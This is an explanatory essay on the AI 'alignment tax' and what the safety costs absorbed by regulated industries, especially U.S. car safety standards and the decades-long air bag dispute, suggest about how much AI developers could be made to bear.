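# How large safety costs regulated industries have been made to absorb, and what that implies for AI

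## The alignment tax and why people look to regulated industries

An AI system is aligned when it pursues the goals that its developers and users intend. The alignment tax, which some researchers call the safety tax, is what developers give up to build an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. It can take the form of extra spending, months of delay, additional computing power (compute) or a less capable product, which is called a capability penalty. Nobody knows how large the tax will be. How large a tax governments could make AI developers bear is a separate question, and the history of other industries offers some evidence. For about a century, governments have required the makers of aircraft, medicines, cars, reactors and chemicals to pay for safety measures that many of them would not have bought voluntarily.

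*Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, describes the two extremes. With no tax, aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so alignment is impossible in practice and the only choice is between unaligned AI and no AI.

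A tax can become prohibitive well below that maximum. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of a proposal to build only AI at the 2010 level. Any developer could comply immediately, but newer systems are so much more valuable that many would keep building them.

Some safety work costs developers nothing on balance. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, a post about the work of the AI company Elicit, counts a measure as a tax only if the company expects it to reduce its profits over the next 3 to 12 months. By that test, training a model on human ratings of its answers is a windfall, because the resulting product sells better. The post gives a similar example from the car industry, where Volvo advertised its crumple zones and airbags for decades. Companies don't need to be forced by regulation to fund safety features they expect to profit from.

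### Paying the tax or reducing it

*Alignment Tax* reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to pay it, which means companies and governments accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. The other is to reduce it until developers will cover the rest without much pressure, either by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing ones easier to align.

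Much technical work aims to reduce the alignment tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds synthetic data to a model's existing training mix. The method needs no new algorithm and, in the paper's tests, had only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique that is simple to add and barely reduces performance. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests reserving expensive safety measures for the few actions that could end in catastrophe. Making one action in a thousand 100 times as costly adds only about 10 percent to the total cost. This works if developers can identify the dangerous actions beforehand, but it doesn't reduce a tax that takes the form of a delay to the whole system. A developer that uses these measures would also still have costs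 about 10 percent higher than a rival that skips them.

So some of the tax probably remains, and two things discourage a company from bearing it voluntarily. Much of the harm from an unsafe system falls on people who are neither its maker nor its customers. And a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists among the market failures in AI. The economist Charles Jones, in an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), calls the situation of the leading AI companies "a classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off.

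### Two firms and one safety cost

An example with invented figures shows how the dilemma works and what changes when every firm must pay for safety. Firms A and B sell the same AI service. Customers buy a total of 1,000 units of work a year from the cheaper firm, or split evenly between the two if prices match. A unit costs $100 to supply without safety measures and $120 with them, and each firm adds $10 for profit. Each firm that skips the measures also costs both firms an expected $2,000 a year in lawsuits and lost public trust.

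If neither firm pays for safety, each sells 500 units at $110, earns $5,000, and loses $4,000 of it to the damage from two unsafe systems. If only A pays, it must charge at least $120 to avoid losing money on each unit, while B stays at $110 and takes all of A's customers. If both pay, the price rises to $130, they still split the market evenly, and each keeps its $5,000.

| Who pays for safety | Price | Firm A's result | Firm B's result |
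|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $110 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Only A | $110 | −$2,000 | $8,000 |
| Only B | $110 | $8,000 | −$2,000 |
| Both | $130 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Whatever A does, B earns more by declining to pay: $8,000 rather than $5,000 if A pays, and $1,000 rather than a $2,000 loss if A declines. The same is true of A. Both therefore decline and earn $1,000 each, although each would earn $5,000 if both paid. A rule that binds them both removes the middle rows of the table, where only one pays. A can then raise its price by $20, which would have lost it all its orders if it had paid alone.

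Pass-through is the share of a cost that firms recover from customers, and the example matches the theory fairly well. According to the *Cost Pass Through Report*, hosted by the British government, a firm in a perfectly competitive market cannot pass on a cost that falls on it alone, but it can pass on some of a cost that falls on the whole industry. That share is larger when customers are less sensitive to price. The example generously assumes that customers absorb the whole cost and buy as much as before. If the 18 percent price rise instead cut demand by 9 percent, each firm would sell about 455 units and earn about $4,550, still far more than $1,000.

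Coordination, meaning any law, treaty or agreement that makes competitors bear the same safety cost, has limits even in this example. Acting alone, A can absorb up to $10 a unit, its whole margin, and still match B's price. If both firms are bound, they can raise their prices to cover the cost, but only as far as customers will pay. If nobody will pay more than $150, a safety measure that costs $60 a unit closes the market. And if a third firm outside the rule sells at $110, A and B can again absorb only $10 a unit while matching its price.

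The table also shows a single decision, when firms really make a long series of them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes a game in which two firms choose their development speed at every moment. When the firms are level with each other, both pause without a rule requiring it, as long as their capabilities are not too far beyond what safety work has made secure, but they race once capabilities pass that point.

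Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described its own position in much the same terms. It has had a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks since 2023, and the early versions committed it to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that commitment, citing "a collective action problem". Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Elsewhere it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

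When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite in February, it also gave a rough idea of how far a single company can go alone. It had introduced, by itself and at reasonable cost, one set of safeguards aimed mainly at people with limited resources who seek chemical or biological weapons. In the example's terms, those safeguards fitted inside the margin. The stricter ones in its earlier plan might not, since Anthropic wrote that they might be impossible without collective action.

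A company that is relaxing a promise has an interest in stressing the pressure from its rivals, so its own account is weak evidence of how strong that pressure is. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not follow. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

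### The inference from other industries

If no AI developer can afford to pay the alignment tax alone, regulated industries are an important precedent, because they faced the same obstacle and governments removed it. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* argues that environmental protection and consumer safety made progress when governments required companies to absorb the extra cost, and that regulation is starting to do the same for AI. A stronger version of the argument is that because governments have made other industries absorb safety costs of a certain size, they could make AI developers absorb an alignment tax of a similar size.

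There are already proposals for how much AI developers should spend on safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites two: OpenAI's voluntary pledge in 2023 to put 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then into aligning superintelligent systems over four years, and a 2024 recommendation by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use. A binding rule of that size would not be extraordinary if the Centre for Future Generations' *We have no science of safe AI* is right that safety investment in pharmaceuticals and nuclear power often exceeds investment in performance. The required tax could also fall well outside this range, since *Safety tax functions* considers anything from 0.1 percent to 1,000 times the spending on capabilities.

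The inference from regulated industries to AI requires a comparable measure of safety costs. Regulators may state the cost of a car standard in dollars per vehicle, while the burden of a drug rule is partly years of waiting, and neither converts directly into a share of an AI developer's compute. Even within one industry, the answer depends on what counts as safety. A large clinical trial shows both whether a medicine is safe and whether it works, so the Centre's claim could be true or false depending on how much of the trial is counted as a safety cost.

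It also needs comparable enforcement. A government can test a car's safety by buying one and crashing it. But for AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, and developers hold much of the relevant information themselves. Gan points out that if a rule reserved a share of compute for safety, an inspector who can see what the chips are doing may still struggle to tell safety research from capability research.

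The kind of cost also matters. Gan models a developer that starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. If extra compute for safety comes from the customers' share, they lose some service but new capabilities still arrive on time, which is similar to a car becoming more expensive. If it comes from capability research, new capabilities arrive late, which is closer to a medicine reaching patients years later. A developer with a rival close behind will resist delay much harder than a loss of service. If the industrial record consists mostly of costs that customers paid in money, it offers little evidence about delay and even less about a capability penalty.

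### Five industries and how governments regulate them

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys AI governance proposals that draw on nuclear power, civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance, mostly to design institutions such as incident reporting and liability. Five industries offer a useful range of examples of how large safety costs can be.

- Carmakers must build seat belts, airbags and other required equipment into every vehicle, so the cost of a standard recurs with each sale.
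- Nuclear power companies need a licence to build and run a reactor, and regulators can demand changes long after construction has begun.
- Drug companies must show in trials that a medicine is safe and effective, which takes years as well as money.
- In aviation, governments certify the aircraft, the airline, the pilots and the maintenance.
- Chemical plants must analyze and control the risk of explosions and toxic releases, a risk that their neighbours share.

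Medicines are the standard example of premarket approval, in which a company may not sell a product until a regulator has approved it. The United States made such approval mandatory for medicines after a toxic preparation of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recounts. The company has to produce the evidence, and it earns nothing from the product during the review. This makes the rule hard to evade, and it makes delay a large part of the cost. Regulators can also require permission at earlier stages, such as testing or construction. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reports that an American manufacturer needs authorization from the aviation regulator before it flight-tests a new aircraft, and that the developer of a test reactor must file a safety analysis and a security plan before building it.

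Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product complies, and the regulator checks afterwards. In the United States, car manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet safety standards, and the government tests a selection of those on sale and can order a recall. New models do not need approval before they are sold, so most of the cost is for engineering and parts. However, a defect may reach the public before anyone outside the company has looked for it.

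A regulator can use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to issue a rule. It estimates the rule's cost and the harm the rule will prevent, puts both in money and compares them. Suppose a safety device adds $200 to each of the 10 million cars sold in a year, or $2 billion in total, and prevents 250 deaths. If the regulator values preventing one death at $10 million, the benefit is $2.5 billion and the device passes. At $300 a car, the total would be $3 billion and the device would fail, even if carmakers and their customers could easily afford it. Where regulators apply this test strictly, the costs on record are limited to what the expected benefits justified, which may be well below what the industry could have absorbed.

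## Choosing a measure of safety cost

The $200 safety device had one obvious price, but most rules don't. To measure a rule's cost, an analyst has to decide which costs to count, what firms would have done without the rule, what to divide the total by, and whether it matters who paid.

Equipment is the easiest cost to count. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) lists what American agencies usually include when they estimate the cost of an environmental rule. They always include equipment and running costs, and sometimes legal costs and waiting time. They leave out disrupted production, discouraged investment and slower innovation, mostly because nobody has credible data on them. Agencies also subtract some savings, such as the better fuel economy from computerized fuel injection, which helped cars meet emission standards. So official figures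 are least reliable on delay and on products that never launch, which are two of the costs that matter most for AI.

The baseline is harder to establish. The cost attributable to a safety rule excludes the cost of anything firms would have done voluntarily, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. Estimates for the American sulfur dioxide limits of 1990, for example, missed about two million tons of reductions that would have happened anyway because of railroad deregulation and other changes unrelated to the limits.

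### One heater, several percentages

Suppose a company sells 100,000 gas heaters a year at $1,000 each, for revenue of $100 million. It spends $90 million a year, including $10 million on research and development. A new rule requires a $40 carbon monoxide sensor in every heater and government approval of every new model. Before the rule, the company fitted the sensor to 60 percent of its heaters.

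Testing and paperwork cost the company $1 million a year. Approval takes six months, and late launches cost it another $3 million a year in profit, even though its rivals have to wait too. The company also abandons a cheap portable heater that would have earned $2 million a year, because the product is too small to justify the work of getting approval.

| Costs counted | Yearly total | Share of revenue | Share of research budget |
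|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors in all heaters | $4.0 million | 4.0% | 40% |
| Only the sensors that the rule added | $1.6 million | 1.6% | 16% |
| Added sensors, testing and paperwork | $2.6 million | 2.6% | 26% |
| All of these plus delay | $5.6 million | 5.6% | 56% |
| All of these plus the abandoned heater | $7.6 million | 7.6% | 76% |

A supporter of the rule can correctly calculate its cost as 1.6 percent, an opponent as 76 percent, and someone in between as 7.6 percent.

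Some of these ratios are more sensible than others. The company doesn't buy sensors out of its research budget, so dividing their cost by that budget is misleading. Only the $1 million for testing plausibly competes with research for money, and that is 10 percent of the research budget. Price is a good denominator for a single unit. Adding a sensor to a heater that previously had none raises the cost of making it by 4 percent of its price. Capital cost makes sense when a rule makes a plant more expensive to build, as it can with a reactor. If the heater factory cost $50 million, the full $7.6 million would be 15 percent of that, but this ratio doesn't mean much because it divides a yearly cost by a one-off cost.

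A company can pass some of its safety costs on to customers. If the heater company raises its price by $20 and sells as many heaters as before, it recovers $2 million of the $2.6 million it spends. Its customers pay that $2 million, wait longer for new models and can't buy the portable heater. The company is left with $0.6 million in spending and $5 million in lost profit. How much firms pass on varies by industry, but passing on the cost of making a heater safely doesn't reduce it.

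For AI, the most useful measure is the cost attributable to a safety rule, as a share of what it would have cost to develop and supply the product without the rule. This matches the definition of the alignment tax. It also excludes safety work that firms would have done anyway, which isn't evidence of what coordination can achieve. Delay and lost products should be reported alongside this figure in their own units, because a six-month delay may matter far more to an AI developer than to a heater company.

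By this measure, the heater rule adds $2.6 million to industry costs of $90 million, or 2.9 percent. It also adds six months per model and led to one abandoned product. Where an industry's costs aren't public, revenue is a reasonable substitute, and here it gives 2.6 percent.

### Why forecasts and measured costs differ

American agencies have to forecast the cost of every major rule but rarely measure it afterwards. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, collected 28 rules with both a forecast and a later assessment. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 and too low for 3.

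The rules were mainly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. Harrington and colleagues' 1999 draft covered 25 of them. They counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure fell within the forecast's stated error bounds or within 25 percent of the forecast. They used only the agencies' own forecasts, since companies have a reason to exaggerate, and relied mostly on academics and independent analysts for the later figures.

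A rule that costs less in total than regulators forecast doesn't show that safety was cheaper than expected, because the rule may also have achieved less. For rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, Harrington and colleagues found that forecasts of cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were often accurate, and that the wrong ones were too low about as often as too high. Total costs were lower than forecast largely because the rules achieved less than the agencies had predicted. After a 1976 standard for coke ovens, for instance, companies spent far less than expected, mainly because many of them didn't fully comply.

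Whether a forecast was right can depend on the measure. The 1999 draft gives a hypothetical rule that an agency expects to cost 100 plants $200,000 each, or $20 million in total. There turn out to be 200 plants, each half as dirty as expected, and each pays $100,000. The agency's estimate of the total is exactly right, but it overestimated the cost per plant by a factor of two, and each unit of pollution removed costs 50 percent more than it expected.

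Innovation explains some of the overestimates. When the EPA first analyzed the phase-out of refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, it didn't expect HFC-134a to be a usable substitute in refrigeration. Nobody could produce it commercially in 1986, yet from 1991 most new American cars had it in their air conditioners. In another case, officials expected a limit on a toxic chemical in cattle to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers adapted and destroyed three.

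Agencies' procedures add to the errors in cost estimates. Officials often soften a rule just before they issue it, without updating the cost estimate. They also tend to assume that firms will use existing technology, partly because they may have to show a court that compliance is feasible. The EPA has acknowledged this problem for power plants, stating that its modelling "cannot anticipate in advance the full spectrum of compliance strategies" (quoted in Legal Planet's *(Mis)Estimating Regulatory Costs*, 2022).

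Costs can also exceed the forecast. Harrington and colleagues mention that a rule requiring a brake light mounted high on the rear of cars cost about twice the forecast. They left it out of their sample because it concerned neither pollution nor workplaces. The US road safety agency at least has a good way to check the cost of car safety rules, because it can take vehicles apart and price the components.

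Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) were more cautious about any general tendency in a later review, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, which covered 28 studies of 13 major EPA rules. For 10 of the 13 rules, firms complied differently than the EPA had expected. Carmakers, for example, met limits on paint fumes largely by changing the paint, whereas the EPA had expected most plants to install expensive equipment to capture the fumes.

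The studies allowed a judgment on total cost for only three rules. The EPA had probably overestimated the cost of two and was roughly right about the third. One of the overestimates was for pulp and paper mills, whose capital costs were 55 percent below the forecast. The agency had probably overestimated the unit costs of four rules for at least some affected firms, and underestimated those of two, on vehicle emissions inspections and locomotives.

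It probably underestimated the cost of a renewable fuel mandate as well. The EPA had counted on large volumes of ethanol made from grasses and farm waste, but the technology didn't reach commercial scale.

Fraas and colleagues decline to say whether the EPA's forecasts are generally too high or too low. Their caution is fairly credible because two of the three work at the EPA, which would benefit from a finding that its rules turn out cheap.

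Measured costs are therefore better evidence than forecasts, provided that firms complied. Where only a forecast exists, it could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Forecasts of the alignment tax could also be much too high if they assume today's methods, or much too low if they rely on a method nobody has yet made to work.

### Compliance work across the American economy

An economy-wide estimate gives a rough check on figures for single industries. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) measures the share of firms' wage spending that goes to complying with rules of every kind.

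They started with a government-backed database of 19,636 tasks that workers do in different occupations. They searched the task descriptions for words such as "regulation" and removed false matches by hand, which left 829 tasks related to regulation. From these they estimated the share of each occupation's time that goes to compliance. On the conservative version of the measure, even compliance officers were estimated to spend only 34 percent of their time on it. They applied these shares to wage data from a survey of about 1.2 million workplaces.

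Between 2002 and 2014, the average firm spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on compliance by the conservative measure and 3.33 percent by a broad one that includes tax compliance. The national total for 2014 was $79 billion by the narrowest count, and $289 billion by a count that uses the broad measure and includes all private workplaces and the equipment that compliance staff use.

The shares were higher in some of the industries most relevant here. On the conservative measure, chemical manufacturers spent 3.3 percent of wages on compliance, utilities 2.7 percent and makers of transport equipment 2.5 percent. Firms with around 500 employees spent a larger share than small or very large ones.

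These numbers are small partly because Trebbi and colleagues exclude structures such as reinforced concrete walls, work that firms contract out, and investments that firms decided not to make. The method also relies on the database's job descriptions, so an engineer who designs a stronger car body probably doesn't count unless the description mentions rules. On the other hand, the estimate covers financial, tax and employment rules as well as safety. It is a decent guide to the cost of paperwork and inspections, but a poor one to the cost of airbags or clinical trials. If an industry did bear safety costs of 20 or 50 percent, most of them must have been in equipment, construction, testing or delay.

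Other estimates use different denominators, so averaging them would be a mistake. The Kenan Institute's *Up to Code* reports an estimate that federal paperwork takes the equivalent of 3.2 percent of working hours. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) puts the cost of disclosure and governance rules at 4.1 percent of market capitalization for the median U.S. public company.

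Totals vary even more. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) cites an estimate that federal regulation cost $2.1 trillion a year as of 2024. The estimate comes from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns for deregulation, and is about seven times the highest total from Trebbi and colleagues. Ten years of inflation and new rules can't explain a gap that large, so most of it must come from differences in what the two estimates include.

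### The industries missing from the list

A survey of existing firms omits firms that closed or never opened. This survivorship bias also affects any list of industries that "absorbed" a safety cost.

Suppose governments impose safety rules on ten industries. In five of them the rules add 5 percent to costs, and all five survive. In the other five the rules add 40 percent, and four shut down. Someone who later studies only the six survivors will find one that pays the 40 percent and may conclude that an industry can absorb that much, even though four of the five industries that faced that cost closed.

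An industry that closed is still evidence about coordination, because the government managed to enforce the rule. It shows that governments can stop a technology, but not that developers could pay a tax of that size and keep building, which is what most people who ask about the alignment tax want to know.

The bias can also occur inside an industry that looks healthy. Existing firms may cope with a rule that deters new ones, and their accounts won't show the deterrent effect. Ewens and colleagues found that regulatory costs affected private firms' decisions about going public more than public firms' decisions about going private.

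Measuring output and new entrants as well as spending partly solves this problem. For reactors, the measure could be how many utilities placed orders after the rules tightened, and for medicines, how many new drugs companies launched. Each measure needs its own baseline, because industries also shrink for reasons other than regulation. For example, the number of public companies in the United States has declined, but Ewens and colleagues attribute only a small fraction of that decline to higher regulatory costs.

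## Estimating the cost of car safety standards

Since 1977, the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has paid contractors to take cars apart and estimate what its safety standards cost. It sets these standards under a 1966 law that Congress passed after a campaign by the lawyer Ralph Nader, rather than in response to any one disaster. The standards apply only to new vehicles, and the first took effect on January 1, 1968.

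*Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (Simons 2024) combines decades of these studies into estimates of what the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) added to vehicles in every model year from 1968 to 2019. NHTSA published the report, and Simons ran its office of regulatory analysis until 2014, so neither is a neutral judge of whether the standards were affordable. But the report describes its method in enough detail for a critic to check it.

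### Taking cars apart

The contractors choose models that sell more than 50,000 a year, ideally the same model before and after a standard took effect. They take the relevant system apart, weigh each part, identify its material and estimate how many minutes of labour it took to make. They then add other variable costs, such as electricity. After NHTSA excludes changes that carmakers made for styling or other unrelated reasons, the remaining difference in cost between the two versions is the direct cost of the standard.

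Customers pay more than the direct cost. At General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, direct costs have averaged about 74 percent of wholesale revenue, and the rest covers research, overheads, depreciation and profit. NHTSA therefore multiplies the direct cost by 1.36 to estimate the wholesale price, then by 1.11 for the dealer's margin. The combined markup is 1.51, so a part that costs $100 in materials and labour counts as $151. The $151 is what a carmaker would charge if it priced the safety part like the rest of the car, not an observed price increase. A carmaker that faces strong competition in small cars may recover the cost on other models.

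NHTSA then separates the costs attributable to the standard from those manufacturers took on voluntarily. Its baseline is the last model year in production on September 1 before it formally proposed the standard. If 30 percent of new cars had the feature in that year, NHTSA treats the cost of the feature in 30 percent of new cars as voluntary in every later year. Once all new cars have the feature, it attributes the cost in the other 70 percent to the standard.

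This approach is consistent, but it can overstate or understate a rule's cost. A popular feature would probably have kept spreading without a rule, so the method may attribute too much of the cost to the rule. Carmakers also install some features early because they expect a rule, and the method counts those as voluntary. Antilock brakes show how much the method affects the estimate. At $402 a car, they are the most expensive item in the 2019 estimate, but carmakers had been adding them voluntarily since 1986. They became attributable only after NHTSA proposed to require electronic stability control, which needs antilock brakes to work, so only $93 of the $402 counts as attributable for passenger cars.

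The 2019 figures are also based on fewer measurements than their precision suggests. Only six technologies have cost estimates from more than one date. Simons used five of those six technologies to estimate how quickly costs fall as production grows, and applied the result to the others.

### What the standards added to a car

For model year 2019, Simons estimates that safety technologies linked to the standards added $2,428 to the average passenger car, or 9.2 percent of its price of $26,385. Simons attributes $1,604 of this, about 6 percent of the price, to the standards themselves. The technologies added $2,269 to the average light truck, a category that includes pickups, minivans and sport utility vehicles, or 5.9 percent of its price of $38,207. Of that, $1,368, or 3.6 percent of the price, was attributable to the standards.

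The cost attributable to the rules is slightly higher as a share of what the vehicle would have cost without them, at about 6.5 percent for cars and 3.7 percent for light trucks.

The technologies also added 239 pounds to the average car, or 7.2 percent of its weight, and 207 pounds to the average light truck, or 4.8 percent. The rules accounted for 165 pounds of the increase in cars and 136 pounds in light trucks. A heavier car uses more fuel, which is the closest thing in this industry to a capability penalty, though a small one.

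| Model year | Voluntary cost per car | Attributable cost per car | Total | Weight added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | $258 | $94 | $352 | 34 lb |
| 1976 | $280 | $327 | $607 | 87 lb |
| 1985 | $250 | $301 | $552 | 77 lb |
| 1996 | $630 | $961 | $1,591 | 151 lb |
| 2008 | $834 | $1,242 | $2,076 | 183 lb |
| 2019 | $823 | $1,604 | $2,428 | 239 lb |

All these costs are in 2019 dollars. The cost per car fell slightly between 1976 and 1985, because NHTSA introduced no major new standards and the existing equipment became cheaper to produce. It then rose quickly in the early 1990s with antilock brakes and front air bags, and again after 2006 with tyre-pressure monitors, side air bags and stability control.

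The largest one-year increase in attributable cost was $185, in model year 2008, which is less than 1 percent of the price of a 2019 car. NHTSA also phases in most new standards so that carmakers don't have to redesign every model at once. For example, a standard might apply to 25 percent of a company's production in the first year and 50 percent in the second. The car industry took half a century to reach an attributable cost of 6 percent, so its experience is only weak evidence that it could have absorbed 6 percent in a year or two.

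Front air bags had the largest cost attributable to the standards in 2019, at $365 a car. Side air bags and window curtains added $200, tyre-pressure monitors $152, and stronger side structures and padding $128. Seat belts cost $206 in total, but only $80 of that was attributable to the standards, because many cars had belts of some kind before the rules.

Simons's estimate leaves out some costs. It excludes equipment that every vehicle already had in 1965, such as basic brakes and headlights, which is reasonable because the rules didn't add it. A more serious omission is the work carmakers did on frames to pass frontal crash tests. They also change frames to save fuel and cut costs, and nobody has isolated the part due to safety. The estimate also omits maintenance and redesign work that didn't lead to new equipment. It excludes automatic braking, lane-departure warnings and similar systems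 because NHTSA had not proposed standards for them by January 2021.

It also doesn't include any estimate for delay or for models that carmakers never launched. Delay is probably small, since carmakers certify their own vehicles. The figures cover only the United States, and many other countries follow United Nations vehicle rules instead.

### How much the benefits depend on the value of a life

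*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) compares these costs with the harm the technologies prevented. From 1968 to 2019, the technologies cost just over $1 trillion, including the extra fuel that heavier vehicles burned, and produced $17.3 trillion in benefits. The share attributable to the standards was 56 percent of the costs and 63 percent of the net benefits.

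Of the $17.3 trillion in benefits, $13.6 trillion, or 79 percent, is the money value that the analysis assigns to preventing lost quality of life. That value depends on how much a regulator thinks a year of life or health is worth. The other $3.7 trillion is economic benefits, such as avoiding medical bills, lost earnings and property damage. Halving the quality-of-life value would leave total benefits of $10.5 trillion, and removing it would still leave benefits more than three times the cost. For 2019 alone, the ratio of benefits to costs was 23 to 1 with quality of life and 5 to 1 without it.

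So the standards as a whole pass a cost-benefit test even if a life has no value beyond its economic output. But the ratio is an average, and the next standard NHTSA might have added could have been much less effective than seat belts, so the ratio doesn't mean NHTSA could have justified 23 times the cost.

### Peltzman's objection

The benefits would be much smaller if safer cars made people drive more dangerously, as the economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). A driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to avoid one, and may drive faster or pay less attention. The extra crashes could cancel the gain from the equipment, and some would kill pedestrians, whom seat belts don't protect.

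Engineering studies at the time implied that American road deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without the required equipment. To test this, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to death rates from the years before federal regulation, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption and the share of young drivers. He then projected the model into the years after regulation began. Actual death rates were close to the projection, so he concluded that drivers had offset virtually all of the gain. He also found that fewer occupants but more pedestrians had died than expected, which fits his explanation.

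If he was right, the cost estimates would still stand, but carmakers and their customers would have got almost nothing for their money. Later research mostly contradicts him on the size of the effect. His result depends on the projection, and other researchers got different answers when they changed the variables in the model. Robert Crandall and John Graham's *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior* (1984) found some offsetting behaviour but still a substantial net saving of lives. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) compared states that made belt use compulsory at different dates. It found that greater belt use reduced deaths among occupants, with no significant increase among pedestrians and cyclists.

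Some offsetting is still plausible, especially for equipment that drivers can feel, such as better brakes. It is less plausible for a steel beam inside a door, which most drivers don't know is there.

### The fight over passive restraints

The slow growth in costs wasn't entirely planned. Front air bags, the largest attributable item, became compulsory only after nearly three decades of dispute.

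In the late 1960s most Americans didn't wear seat belts, so in 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed requiring passive restraints, such as air bags or belts that fasten themselves, which protect people without their having to do anything. By 1972 it had settled on a deadline of August 1975 for all new cars. Until then, carmakers could instead install ordinary belts with an ignition interlock, which prevented the engine from starting until the people in front buckled up.

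Most 1974 models had the interlock, and drivers hated it. Within about a year, Congress forbade the department to require interlocks and gave itself the power to veto a passive-restraint rule. An interlock was cheap compared with an air bag, but the low price didn't make the rule politically safe, because people objected when their cars wouldn't start.

The department suspended the passive-restraint requirement in 1976. Brock Adams, the new transportation secretary, reinstated it in 1977. It was to apply to large cars from model year 1982 and to all cars by 1984. The Reagan administration took office in 1981, when American carmakers were in financial trouble, and NHTSA rescinded the rule that October, before it took effect.

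NHTSA's reason was that carmakers planned to comply almost entirely with automatic belts, and owners could detach most of these belts and leave them unused. The agency could therefore no longer be confident that a requirement costing about $1 billion would save many lives. Insurance companies, which pay for injuries, challenged the decision in court.

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the rescission was unlawful. Even if NHTSA was right about detachable belts, it had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring air bags. The Court wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the air bag. NHTSA could still rescind the rule, but only with a reasoned explanation. This made it harder for a new administration to repeal safety rules simply because it disliked them.

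A new rule, issued in 1984 under Secretary Elizabeth Dole, required carmakers to phase in automatic protection, starting in model year 1987 and covering all cars by model year 1990. The requirement would lapse if states containing two-thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws that met federal criteria by April 1989. Carmakers lobbied for such laws and many states passed them, but too few met the criteria, so the requirement survived.

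Carmakers could still comply with automatic belts, and many did. Congress ended that option in 1991 by directing NHTSA to require air bags. According to Simons, the rule covered at least 95 percent of each company's cars built from September 1996 and all cars built from September 1997. Most carmakers acted before the rule required them to, and the share of new cars with driver air bags rose from 3 percent in model year 1989 to over 99 percent in 1995.

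### What the delay cost and what air bags cost

The first cars subject to the 1984 rule appeared 17 years after the original proposal. Front air bags became compulsory in all new cars 28 years after the proposal and 22 years after the 1975 deadline. Most of the delay came from politics and litigation, though some of it was useful because air bags needed improvement. In 1997, when air bags were already common, NHTSA had to relax part of its crash test so that carmakers could install less forceful designs, because the early ones endangered children and some other occupants.

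Cost helps explain why carmakers fought air bags so hard. Two air bags were later measured to cost about $550 per car in 2019 dollars, so putting them in 10 million cars a year would have cost $5.5 billion annually.

The costs claimed during the dispute were higher than that. In 1984 the Department of Transportation estimated that air bags for the driver and front passenger would add about $320 to the price of a car (roughly $700 in 2019 dollars). Carmakers often quoted $800 or more (roughly $1,700). Each side's figure depended heavily on how many cars it assumed would have air bags, so the comparison is only approximate.

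| Air bags measured | Model years | Cost in 2019 dollars | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 1987 | $529 | 26 lb |
| Driver only | 1992–1996 | $394 | 13 lb |
| Driver and passenger | 1992–1996 | $550 | 27 lb |
| Driver and passenger | 2007 | $389 | 13 lb |

The department's estimate was therefore about a quarter too high for the mid-1990s, and the industry's was about three times too high. The industry's claim was less absurd when it was made. In 1987, when fewer than 1 percent of new cars had a driver air bag, that single air bag cost $529. Mass production reduced the cost, but carmakers had no reason to begin it while they expected to defeat the rule. By 2007, two air bags with sensors to protect children and small adults cost less than one basic air bag had 20 years earlier. Simons notes that NHTSA's weaker test for unbelted occupants may explain part of the fall in cost. The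 samples were also small, and the 2007 figure comes from four vehicles.

### Automatic emergency braking

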